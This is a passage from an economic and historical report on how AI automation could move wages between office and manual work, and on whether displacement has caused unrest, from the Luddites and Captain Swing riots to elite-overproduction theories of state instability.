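| 30% | 0.86 | 2.97 | 60% | 29% |
| 50% | 0.85 | 3.50 | 72% | 24% |
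| 90% | 0.75 | 4.21 | 93% | 18% |
| All | 0.70 | 4.35 | 100% | 16% |

Between no automation and half automation, output grows 4.6 times and the physical workforce 4.0 times, so the wage rises by about 31%. Between half and full automation, output grows by only 24% because intelligence is saturating, while the physical workforce grows by 40%. The wage therefore falls by 18%, though it still ends slightly above its starting point. In the baseline, the danger is that workers lose earlier wage gains rather than that they fall into poverty.

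The labour share falls throughout, even while wages are rising. Wages are 31% higher by the halfway point, but output has more than quadrupled, and most of the increase goes to the owners of AI and physical capital. Governments that depend on taxing wages would see their tax base shrink relative to output. Bara gets a better result for workers in his extension of an earlier growth model, where the labour share settles at one half once machines do all the cognitive work. His example leaves out buildings and tools, so people don't have to share the income from physical work with the owners of equipment.

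The numbers shouldn't be taken literally. Output jumps hugely at the start because a large stock of idle AI is put to use, and Kording and Marinescu chose the weights of 0.7 on physical capital and 0.2 on physical output specifically to illustrate a hump. We also can't use the baseline to work out where we are on the curve. They suggest that computers had automated about 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018, and at that point the baseline wage is already about 0.85, which would mean that nearly all the gains are behind us. But the same solution puts 48% of workers in physical jobs, compared with 30% in their data.

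Crowding in manual work could be severe or fairly mild, depending also on how much of the economy's work AI can do without a body. If 70% of workers are in the intelligence sector and all of them leave it, the physical workforce grows by 233%, and by the wage formula output would have to grow by the same percentage to keep wages steady. If only 37% of workers move, the share of jobs that Dingel and Neiman estimated people could do from home, both figures fall to 59%. The Burning Glass Institute counts 31.9 million white-collar workers, about 19% of the US labour force. On that narrow definition, output would have to rise by 23%.

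### What would remove the hump

Changing one value at a time shows which assumptions the later fall in wages depends on. These figures come from the same equations at three levels of automation.

| Change from the baseline | Wage at none | At half | At full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Weight on physical output 0.35, not 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Twice as much physical capital | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
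| Intelligence replaces physical output more easily (elasticity 0.9) | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

Giving physical output a larger weight removes the hump in wages. If people spend more of their money on housing, meals and care, and less on digital goods and services, there is enough work for those who move into manual jobs. Doubling physical capital keeps the hump but raises wages, so that they are higher at full automation than at their peak in the baseline, because more kitchens and vans create work for more cooks and drivers.

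Wages fall most when people can easily replace in-person services with digital ones. If online therapy replaces the clinic and a film at home replaces the theatre, AI competes with physical workers as well as office workers, and the wage ends about a third below where it started. Total output also grows most in this case. Kording and Marinescu see a possible social conflict here, because the people who gain from the extra output would not be the people who lose wages.

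Wages also depend on the amount of AI. Automating a task that people used to do can lower wages, but putting more AI to work on tasks it already does raises them by making the remaining human work more productive. Kording and Marinescu's baseline holds the amount of AI fixed. When they let it double every six months while automation runs to completion over five years, wages rise throughout and then level off. Doubling every two years is also enough to keep wages from falling.

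If the baseline stock doubles every six months, the equations give a wage of about 4.6 after five years, which is seven times the starting wage and close to the ceiling of about 4.8. If it doubles every two years, the wage is about 2.1. These gains are smaller than they look, because physical output only a little more than doubles in either case. Most of the gain would be in things that AI supplies, so a worker might have excellent legal advice but still be unable to afford a bigger flat.

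One indicator to watch is the physical sector's share of employment, because in the model automation can lower wages only if that share is rising. In 2025, Kording and Marinescu cited evidence that it was stable or even falling, because firms that didn't use AI, many of them in physical trades such as food service, were growing more slowly. Since then, US white-collar employment has shrunk while other employment has grown. Office and physical work don't match those two groups exactly, but the condition is probably now met. That isn't enough to show that wages will fall, because a similar shift also occurs along the part of the model's curve where wages rise.

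### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) present a model in which wages rise and then fall, even though it doesn't separate physical from cognitive work. They rank all tasks, including physical ones, by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground counts as a complex task because it takes a lot of computation. As computing improves, machines take over tasks in order, starting with those that need the least computation.

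Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful machines take over tasks that scarce workers used to do. But eventually too few tasks are left to occupy everyone. Some people then have to do work that machines can do equally well, and they are paid no more than it costs to use a machine. Wages can fall abruptly at this point. In one example, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

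That example holds the stock of machines constant, but high returns would attract investment. More machines make workers scarce again and raise their pay, so the outcome depends on whether automation or investment moves faster. Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario is the closest to the interim period. In this scenario, AI rapidly takes over cognitive jobs but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse within a few years, then start to grow around year nine, when the economy has built enough capital for labour to become scarce again.

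The nine-year figure comes from illustrative numbers, but the mechanism suggests that the fall in wages could be temporary even if robots don't improve. A later recovery would still be little help to a 55-year-old worker. The recovery also depends on investors being able to build more of what production needs. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages in the model peak after about ten years and don't recover, even with slow, steady automation.

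The two models differ on what kind of investment is needed. In Korinek and Suh's model, capital can go into any task that machines do. Kording and Marinescu separate AI from physical equipment, which takes much longer to build. The average price of an industrial robot has fallen, but slowly, from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years. The present building boom is mostly in data centres, which add to the stock of AI. This helps physical workers indirectly but doesn't give them more vans or kitchens.

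In a third model, from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers wages only if it can replace labour far more easily than existing estimates indicate. It reduces the labour share under a much weaker condition, because output rises faster than the wage. Economists therefore disagree about whether wages will fall, but all these models point to a smaller labour share. Most existing estimates are based on technologies that left people plenty of other work, so they may not apply to an economy where AI does nearly all office work.

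### Why workers might want AI to be far better than they are

The economist Benjamin Jones makes an optimistic argument in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), saying that workers who lose their jobs to AI should hope it does those jobs far better than they did. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker takes the job but barely lowers prices, and its owner collects most of the worker's former wage. If the machine is thousands of times cheaper, its product becomes almost free. Baumol's cost disease then benefits workers, because spending and wages shift to the bottlenecks, the things that are still hard to produce.

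His main example is farming, which once employed 80% to 90% of American workers and now employs less than 2%. Yet real income per worker is about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income. A pound of corn costs about ten cents at the farm gate, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shops, which still need people. Computers have followed the same pattern. They are everywhere, but business spending on computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of GDP.

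The saturation model supports much of this, and in it workers do worse with a little AI than with a great deal. If every intelligence task were automated with half the baseline amount of AI, the wage would fall from 0.65 to about 0.39. With about a thousand times the baseline amount, the result of doubling every six months for five years, the wage would be 4.6 and the labour share would recover from 16% to 34%. The intelligence sector's share of income would drop from 54% to less than 2% because its product would become so cheap.

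But the gains from a bottleneck go to whoever controls it, and that may not be the workers. In the same calculation, the share of income going to owners of physical capital rises from 30% to 64%. If kitchens are scarce and cooks are not, the landlord gets the gain. More investment would shift some of this back to workers, except where the scarce item is land in a popular city. Jones also warns that rapid automation can overwhelm workers who would have coped with gradual change, and that someone who was very good at the old job may find only worse ones. Once machines can do everything, including physical work, human labor is no longer a bottleneck.

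### What happens to people who cannot move

The saturation model assumes that workers can change sector instantly and at no cost, that every worker is as good as any other at every job, and that there is no unemployment. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge the first two simplifications. They note that changing sector is costly in practice, so wages could fall sharply in the short to medium term even if they eventually rise, but they don't estimate the costs.

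Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes almost the opposite, that people have particular skills and can do only the work that uses them. He divides this work into two types. Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless there is more of that work or its price soars. His examples include producing energy, supplying food and shelter, policing and maintaining infrastructure, and much of this is manual. The amount of supplementary work, such as design, hospitality or customer support, can stay the same while the economy grows.

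In the long run, Restrepo expects machines to do all the bottleneck work, including physical tasks. A person's wage then equals the cost of the computing that would replace them. The wage stays above zero because computing is never free, but it stops growing with the economy, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

His account of the transition is more relevant to the interim period. If computing power is the limit, automation comes gradually and people have time to shift between the tasks they know. If the limit is know-how, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and wages change abruptly. Workers whose tasks machines can't yet do earn large temporary premiums. When AI learns the last task that uses a certain skill, people with that skill have no other tasks to move to, and their pay drops to the cost of the computing that can do their work. If robotics remains unsolved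 during the interim period, electricians would earn the premiums and many programmers would see their pay drop.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't lose. If 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as before, they would produce as much as they used to. If markets are efficient, this move can't increase total output, so they must already be earning at least that much in the AI economy. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI companies have made more expensive. It also applies only to a representative group of workers, in which gains and losses average out.

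In real economies, workers can move between office and manual jobs, but not freely. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, treat the point at which office workers begin to consider manual jobs as a milestone separate from any test of what AI can do. In their model, AI lowers the pay of cognitive work relative to manual work, and they think this point could come soon. Their advice on whether to tax AI reverses once it is reached. However, office workers will find it much harder to get manual jobs than to consider them.

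If a 50-year-old lawyer spent four years on low pay qualifying as an electrician and retired at 65, she would have eleven years to recover the cost, while a school leaver would have more than forty. A contractor choosing between them for an apprenticeship can also see that the school leaver has more working years ahead. The lawyer may have a mortgage based on her old salary, and bad knees that make it hard to work in crawl spaces. Her knowledge of contract law wouldn't help her wire a house. Korinek and Suh point out that when a skill is automated, the people who invested most in it lose the most.

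Most growing jobs require a credential that takes time to earn. Displaced professionals who can't wait will look for work that requires little or no training, such as delivery, cleaning, waiting tables and some care work. This would probably hurt the lowest-paid manual workers first, even though AI can't do their jobs. Licensed electricians and plumbers would probably get more customers without many new rivals. If AI guided beginners through this skilled work, electricians and plumbers would face more competition unless the licensing rules stayed in place.

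Status does not appear in the wage equation either. A senior accountant who becomes a care assistant may lose her title, her colleagues and the respect that came with her profession, and a generous payment wouldn't replace them. Jones counts loss of identity among the drawbacks of changing jobs. The title of Restrepo's paper, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to something similar. Restrepo writes that work used to give people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. Manual workers could gain status in the interim period because the economy would visibly depend on them, which might make the reversal harder for some professionals to accept.

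### How average pay can rise while most workers lose

The saturation equations also show what happens if nobody can change sector, a deliberately extreme case that Kording and Marinescu do not run. It starts from the first row of the worked example, where 18% of people do physical work, 82% do intelligence work and everyone earns 0.65. AI then becomes able to do every intelligence task.

The physical workers' wage rises to about 6.1, more than nine times what it was, because AI has multiplied the demand for their work and no one else can move into it. The office workers, who make up four fifths of the workforce, now compete directly with AI, and their wage falls by more than 80%, to about 0.11. The average wage still rises by more than 80%, to about 1.2, so a newspaper could truthfully report a large increase in average pay even though most workers had lost most of their income.

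If workers can move freely between jobs, everyone in the same economy earns 0.70. Compared with the case where office workers are stuck in office work, office workers earn much more, manual workers earn much less, and output is about 50% higher because people work where they are most useful. Barriers to changing jobs therefore protect manual workers' wages but reduce office workers' wages and total output. An electricians' association and a group of unemployed accountants would have opposite interests in the rules for becoming an electrician, even if both blamed AI companies for the disruption.

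*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds a similar division in a model where people also build the AI. During the transition, pay falls for workers whom AI can replace and rises for those whose work complements it. Average pay can rise even if more workers lose than gain, because a few very large gains can outweigh many losses.

Official averages can also mislead because they usually cover only people who have jobs. Suppose an office employs eight experienced people at $100,000 and two juniors at $50,000. Its average salary is $90,000. If it stops employing juniors, the average rises to $100,000 although nobody has had a raise. Employers are now cutting back mainly by not hiring beginners, so average office pay could look healthy for years. Following the same people over time, including those who leave office work or never get into it, would show much more clearly who is losing.

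## Did earlier machines that replaced workers cause unrest?

Machines that replaced workers sometimes led to serious violence, but usually did not. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, and English farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. American telephone operators did not revolt when dial equipment took over much of their work between 1920 and 1940, and most of the long decline in farm work also passed without attacks on machines. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, call unrest over technological unemployment rare so far, but warn that the calm is not inevitable. The state put down the unrest in both English cases and kept functioning.

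### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who destroyed machines between 1811 and 1816. They signed threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice who had supposedly smashed two knitting frames in 1779. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. In each region, workers attacked the machines that threatened their own trade. Midlands knitters broke wide frames that made cheap, inferior goods. In Yorkshire the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, broke the shearing frames that did the same job. Lancashire weavers attacked steam-powered looms.

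Many Luddites were skilled machine operators, and they objected mainly to employers who used machines to get around customary pay and standards. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called their tactic "collective bargaining by riot". Workers scattered across small workshops couldn't easily hold a strike, but they could threaten an employer's equipment. The Luddites were also desperate, because the war with Napoleon had disrupted trade, unemployment was high and food was expensive. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the machines on the unrest from that of the slump.

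The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had led into Portugal in 1808. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, over Lord Byron's objections, and prosecutors later charged more than 60 men at a mass trial in York. The courts freed 30 but hanged others or transported them overseas. The middle and upper classes strongly supported the government, so the Luddites had few allies with political power.

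Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, reports that handloom weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, because mechanised spinning had made yarn plentiful and weavers scarce. By 1830 it was back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. Another machine had ruined the trade, so weavers' wages rose and then fell much as they do in the saturation model. In 1826, when a quarter of Bolton's handloom weavers had no work, weavers in Lancashire rioted for three days. Some manufacturers then tried to introduce a minimum wage, but the government would not enforce it.

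### Captain Swing and the threshing machines

The largest wave of unrest in English history began in Kent in August 1830 and grew over two years to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) quotes a description of labourers burning farmhouses, driving out the officials who ran poor relief and sending letters signed by the mythical Captain Swing. Above all, they attacked threshing machines, 514 of them in the second half of 1830 alone. The army ended the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

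Threshing means separating grain from its husks. Labourers did it by hand through the winter, when farms had little other work, and earned up to half their winter income from it. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. Caprettini and Voth found that winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, while summer unemployment was no different.

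Caprettini and Voth located the machines by searching 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned them, such as notices of farms for sale, and by adding machines listed in official farming surveys. They matched these locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and about 13.6% of those without one.

This comparison could understate or overstate the effect of machines on riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or some other local problem may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore needed something that affected where farmers bought machines but had no other reason to affect riots, and they chose soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. On average, a parish with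 only heavy soil had about 0.034 fewer recorded machines and about 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 / 0.034).

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too high to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so machines alone would have caused 0.40 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that occurred. The margin of error is wide, but even at its lower end machines would account for nearly two thirds of the riots. A direct comparison of parishes, without the soil method, gives only about 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine, or 7% to 8% of the total. This is probably much too low because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for one.

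The soil method would fail if wheat districts had some other reason to riot in 1830, such as that year's poor harvest. Caprettini and Voth allow for how well each parish suited cereals in general, and they show that soil had no clear link with unrest before 1830, though unrest was so rare then that a weak link would be hard to detect. The evidence that machines were an important cause is strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

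The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the more distant half, probably because labourers near the towns could leave for work there. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land for private use. Many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep on this land before it was enclosed. Both results come from the direct comparison of parishes, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

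Voth told the American Economic Association that without a robust welfare system, tensions were bound to erupt. England had poor relief, but it was under growing strain. Rioters attacked the officials who ran it, which suggests that a welfare system can itself become a target when people resent it.

The riots had some effect despite the repression. In an earlier working paper, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. They also cite research linking the riots to the 1832 reform of Parliament, which gave the vote to more of the middle class but not to farm labourers.

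### The Engels' pause

Both waves of violence came when ordinary workers were gaining little from economic growth. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. Allen estimates that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%.

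Allen explains the change with a model in which new technology raises the demand for capital. Capital is scarce at first, so the rate of profit rises, from about 10% to over 20% in his figures. Savings come from profits and rents, so higher profits pay for more mills and machines. By the mid-nineteenth century, investment had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" follows a similar pattern but with a much quicker recovery.

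Crafts agrees that living standards rose slowly but disputes that capitalists gained at workers' expense. Labour's share of national income equals the real wage divided by output per worker, as long as both use the same prices. Allen had adjusted wages for the price of what workers bought, such as food. Crafts adjusted them for the price of everything the economy produced, including cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper and which Britain largely exported. His estimates set each series at 100 in 1770:

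| Year | Output per worker | Wages, in what workers bought | Wages, in what the economy produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

On this measure, labour's share of income fell from 61% in 1770 to 56% in 1800 and was back at 61% by 1830. Crafts argues that any Engels' pause was short and shallow, and came in the late eighteenth century. Profits took a growing share of income in his figures, but landlords bore the loss. Allen's *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income* instead dates the surge in inequality to between 1800 and 1840.

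The disagreement matters less for explaining unrest, because even by Crafts's figures, what a wage could buy rose by less than 5% between 1790 and 1830, a period that covers most of both waves. But four decades of stagnation can't explain why the violence came in short bursts, in years when food was expensive, and among workers in particular trades.

Stagnant wages may also have had causes other than machines. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that slow wage growth was a good outcome given how fast the population was rising. In his earlier paper, he estimates that the same population growth would have cut wages by about 25% in earlier times. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Britain's industrial revolution is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a labour-saving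 technology spreads quickly through a whole economy.

### The telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, a telephone caller in an American city asked an operator for a number, and the operator connected the line by hand. By the early 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and about half of its staff were operators, mostly young women. The company then began to install dial telephones and mechanical switches. Each changeover to the new system, called a cutover, took a few minutes after two or three years of preparation.

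*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 smaller cities that had switched to dial telephones by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. After the switch, the number of young women working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. About 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women disappeared permanently. Because turnover among operators was high, the loss may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of the women in some age groups.

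Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to follow women who changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched to automatic dialling were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a fall of roughly a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those still in work were about 10 points more likely to have dropped to a lower-paying occupation.

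Women who entered the labour market later did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because most of those who might have become operators found work as typists, secretaries or restaurant workers. Secretarial work grew mainly in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take patient notes. The youngest women more often ended up in restaurants, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross write in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a summary for general readers, that people at the time wrongly feared these opportunities were gone for good. But where the Great Depression hit hardest, cutovers did reduce young women's employment.

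Feigenbaum and Gross study jobs rather than protest, so we have to infer why no revolt followed. Turnover is probably the main reason. Up to 40% of operators left each year, and at that rate only about a fifth of the staff would remain after three years (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22). A company with three years to prepare could lose most of its permanent operators without dismissing anyone, if it filled the gaps with temporary staff. An office where 10% leave each year would still have 73% of its people after three years.

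Operators would also have found it hard to organise. Some had belonged to unions and gone on strike before 1920, but company-run unions replaced the independent ones in the early 1920s. Telephone companies automated one city at a time, so operators in different places lost their jobs years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. The companies also asked local businesses to help find work for the women who lost their jobs. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that a year later 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had jobs elsewhere, many of them after a period of unemployment and at lower pay.

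### Farming, the slow case

Far more people left farming than ever worked at a switchboard. Benjamin Jones describes how farming's share of American jobs fell from at least 80% to under 2%. Over about 230 years, the share shrank by an average of about 1.6% a year. If people work for forty years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so at this average pace farming could shrink if some farmers' children chose other work, and few adults would have to give up a trade they already knew.

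The pace was faster than the average in some decades, particularly after tractors arrived, and there was some rural unrest. American farmers formed a powerful protest movement in the 1890s and tried to withhold their produce from market in the early 1930s, but they were angry mainly about prices, debts and railway charges. Many farmers also owned the machines that reduced the need for labour, so they shared in the savings, whereas an English labourer in 1830 lost his winter wages to his employer's machine.

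### What separated the violent cases from the quiet ones

The table compares the four cases on five conditions that could explain the difference.

| | Luddites | Captain Swing | Telephone operators | American farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years to decades | Decades, faster after 1810 | Minutes in a city, decades nationally | About two centuries |
| Concentration | Textile districts | Neighbouring grain villages | A small share of jobs in many cities | Widespread |
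| Other work nearby | Scarce in the slump | Scarce far from industrial towns | Offices, shops and restaurants | Growing towns |
| Hunger | Common | Common after a poor harvest | Uncommon before the Depression | Uncommon in most periods |
| Right to vote | Very few | Very few | Women aged 21 and over, from 1920 | Most men, and later women, but few black Southerners |

Four cases can't show which condition mattered most, and historians may overlook job losses that caused no trouble. Comparing parishes within the Swing riots gives better evidence, because the parishes had the same government and went through the same bad year.

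Speed alone did not determine whether machines caused unrest. Dial equipment replaced a city's telephone operators in minutes, whereas the threshing machine was 44 years old when the riots began. Caprettini and Voth describe the operators' replacement as gradual, while Feigenbaum and Gross call it more abrupt than most automation likely today. Both descriptions are fair, since the change was sudden in each city but slow across the country. Operators were also a small group, about 0.5% of American workers outside farming, while farm labourers were the largest group of workers in most English counties.

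In this respect, the interim period could be closer to the violent cases. Office workers are a far larger group than telephone operators were, and software can reach every office at once, whereas engineers had to replace operators one city at a time. So far, office jobs have declined slowly, as in the quiet cases. The danger would grow if offices cut jobs faster than workers leave them.

Office workers cluster in large cities, but losing their jobs may not bring them together as the loss of winter work did in a village. A graduate who never gets hired has no former colleagues to organise with. Office workers also have no obvious machine to break. A labourer who smashed the thresher in a local barn might get his winter work back, but damaging a distant data centre would not restore anyone's job at an insurance office.

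The availability of other work nearby is the condition with the best evidence, and the interim period only partly meets it. Manual jobs are available, but many are hard for office workers to enter. Women who might have become telephone operators often became typists or secretaries instead, but AI threatens those jobs along with other office work. The losses also fall on different people. Young women entering the labour market adapted well to the dial telephone, whereas young people have so far fared worst in occupations exposed to AI.

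Hunger is much less likely among displaced office workers in rich countries, who usually have savings, relatives or public benefits to rely on. They are more likely to lose a house than to go without food. That should make sudden riots rarer, as long as the benefits last. It may do less to prevent organised political anger, which doesn't depend on hunger.

The right to vote also makes a peaceful outcome more likely, since English weavers and labourers had almost no lawful way to change policy. But it probably explains little about the operators, because many were under 21 and too young to vote. Today's office workers can vote, and many have money, legal knowledge and contacts in government. In 1812 the middle classes backed the troops against the Luddites. But in the interim period, many of the people losing their jobs would be middle class, so a government would find it harder to treat them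 as a threat from outside respectable society.

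## Does losing educated positions destabilise a state?

The loss of educated positions can help bring down a state that is already weak, but most people who lose such positions don't rebel. After China abolished its civil service exam in 1905, more revolutionaries came from the areas where the exam had offered the best prospects. In the 1990s Russia lost more than half its research jobs, and its scientists mostly emigrated, changed careers or waited for unpaid wages. The theory of elite overproduction, which underlies many fears about AI and displaced professionals, fits China much better than Russia.

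### Three pressures on a state

The political scientist Jack Goldstone first set out the theory in 1986 to explain the English revolution of the 1640s. In *A review essay on End Times* (2023), he discusses how Peter Turchin extended it and applied it to the present-day United States. The theory traces revolutions to three pressures that build up over decades: ordinary people's living standards fall behind economic growth, the number of people who expect high positions outgrows the number of positions, and the state runs into debt and loses public trust.

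These pressures reinforce one another. When wages lag behind output, more income goes to the top, and more people have the money to compete for elite positions. This competition splits the elite into factions, which protect their own wealth and resist the taxes the state needs. Some of the losers form a counter-elite and organise scattered discontent into a movement.

Protests in three former Soviet countries show that the outcome can depend on whether people who already hold power stay loyal to the government. In Russia in 2011 and Belarus in 2020, the army and senior officials stayed loyal, and mass protests faded within a year. In Ukraine in 2014, wealthy businessmen and leading members of parliament went over to the opposition, and the president fled. Goldstone takes this comparison from Turchin's book *End Times*.

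The theory doesn't predict when a revolt will start. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, compare revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly until a sudden event releases it. They argue that researchers can measure the pressure, but nobody can foresee the trigger.

### How Turchin measures political stress

Turchin's index multiplies three numbers:

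stress = popular pressure × elite pressure × state weakness

popular pressure = (1 / w) × urban share of the population × share aged 20 to 29

elite pressure = (1 / ε) × (e / s)

state weakness = (public debt / GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

Here w is workers' pay and ε is average elite income, each divided by GDP per person. The elite's share of the population is e, and s is the number of government employees per head, which stands in for the supply of positions. The index is the product of three parts, so a 10% rise in all three raises it by 33%, and halving any one of them halves it.

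Turchin doesn't count the elite. He calculates its size from wages, assuming that the elite grows whenever w is below a certain level. He then divides all the income that workers don't receive among the elite, which gives ε = (1 − wλ) / e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. Putting the equations together gives:

elite pressure = e² / [s × (1 − wλ)]

Doubling the size of the elite therefore quadruples elite pressure. But this method would miss much of what people fear from AI. Suppose workers receive half of national income and automation cuts that to 40%. Popular pressure rises by 25%. The formula assigns the extra income to the elite, who now look richer, so elite pressure falls by 17% and total stress rises by only about 4% until the elite grows. The formula would not capture the situation of a dismissed lawyer who receives none of that income. Direct data on the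 elite would help, and *Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2025) used present-day figures instead of simulating this part of the index.

The theory's best-known success is Turchin's 2010 forecast that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next ten years. Unrest in Western countries had been declining for decades when he made it. Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of demonstrations and riots involving at least 100 people. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern.

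Turchin correctly predicted that unrest would rise when many commentators expected continued calm. But unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built a full model, so a shared cause such as the 2008 financial crisis could explain much of it. The new unrest was also milder than the American wave of the 1960s, which was dominated by riots. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one. Because the forecast was about instability in general, its success is weak evidence about the chance of civil war.

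### Heath's argument about AI

Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at the RAND Corporation, applied the theory to AI in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He believes popular pressure is already high in the United States, where working-class incomes have largely stagnated since the 1970s and trust in government has rarely exceeded 20% since 2008. Earlier automation mostly hurt people without degrees, who lacked the organisation to reverse their losses. AI that could do the work of lawyers, analysts and programmers would also hurt a large group of people who have resources and connections.

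In Heath's scenario, these displaced professionals oppose the leaders who backed AI, and people who were already angry readily listen to them. The government tries to suppress them, and the conflict grows into civil war or revolution. He thinks democracies may be especially vulnerable because they are less willing than dictatorships to purge surplus elites. Rival factions might instead use state institutions against each other.

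Heath imagines positions disappearing within a few years, much faster than the change in most of the theory's historical cases. Turchin and Goldstone describe aspirants multiplying over a generation or more. A sudden loss would give people a shared grievance and an obvious culprit, but little time to build the parties, networks and loyalties that a counter-elite needs.

The scenario also depends on an alliance between displaced professionals and manual workers, which the interim period could make difficult. If manual workers' pay rises while office workers lose their jobs, popular pressure may fall as elite pressure rises. Heath himself expects some workers to feel that professionals are getting what they deserve. An unemployed consultant would have trouble leading electricians who are doing well and don't want him in their trade. However, Turchin and Korotayev warn that better living standards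 don't end a period of instability until the surplus of elites has also shrunk.

Heath uses the word "elite" loosely. He defines non-elites as the bottom 90% of earners, but much of his evidence for a surplus of elites concerns graduates, who make up more than a third of American adults. In nineteenth-century China, the gentry and their immediate families were about 2% of the population. American office workers are a far larger share of the population, and most have probably never expected to hold power. An accounts clerk who loses her job probably wants another with similar pay. The theory is about people who want power, so it applies to only some displaced office workers.

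### How often do crises end in collapse?

Heath reports that about 75% of past societies in this predicament suffered some form of political collapse. The figure comes from Turchin's work with CrisisDB, a database of historical crises. As Goldstone explains, the database covers countries that had already entered the crisis phase, and three-quarters of those crises ended in revolution, civil war or both. It doesn't show how many societies had too many aspirants and never reached a crisis. If 100 countries had surplus elites and 20 of them fell into crisis, 15 would go on to revolution or civil war. The risk from surplus elites would then be 15%, although the risk once a crisis had begun would still be 75%. (The 100 and the 20 are invented, because nobody has made the count.)

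Tests of the theory have a similar weakness. Turchin and Korotayev list 21 cases or groups of cases that researchers have examined in detail, and all of them are crises. Such studies can show that surplus elites were common before revolutions, but not how often societies had surplus elites and no crisis followed. Without those cases, researchers can't estimate how likely surplus elites are to lead to a crisis.

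The wider database also makes the outcome of a crisis seem less predictable. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025), which Turchin co-wrote, compared 168 crises and found their consequences so varied that there was no typical crisis. *Flattening the Curve on Societal Crisis*, a SUERF article by members of the same research team, reports that the vast majority of more than 150 crises led to mass death, failed institutions, civil war or complete collapse. A country's problems beforehand didn't reveal which of these it would suffer.

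Some states avoided or postponed revolution after reforms. Britain began a long series of political reforms in 1832 and avoided the revolutions that spread across the continent in 1848. Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s and postponed revolution for about half a century. Goldstone accepts both examples but is pessimistic about the United States. He also says he is far from an objective reviewer, as he founded the theory and has long collaborated with Turchin.

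### China after the exam

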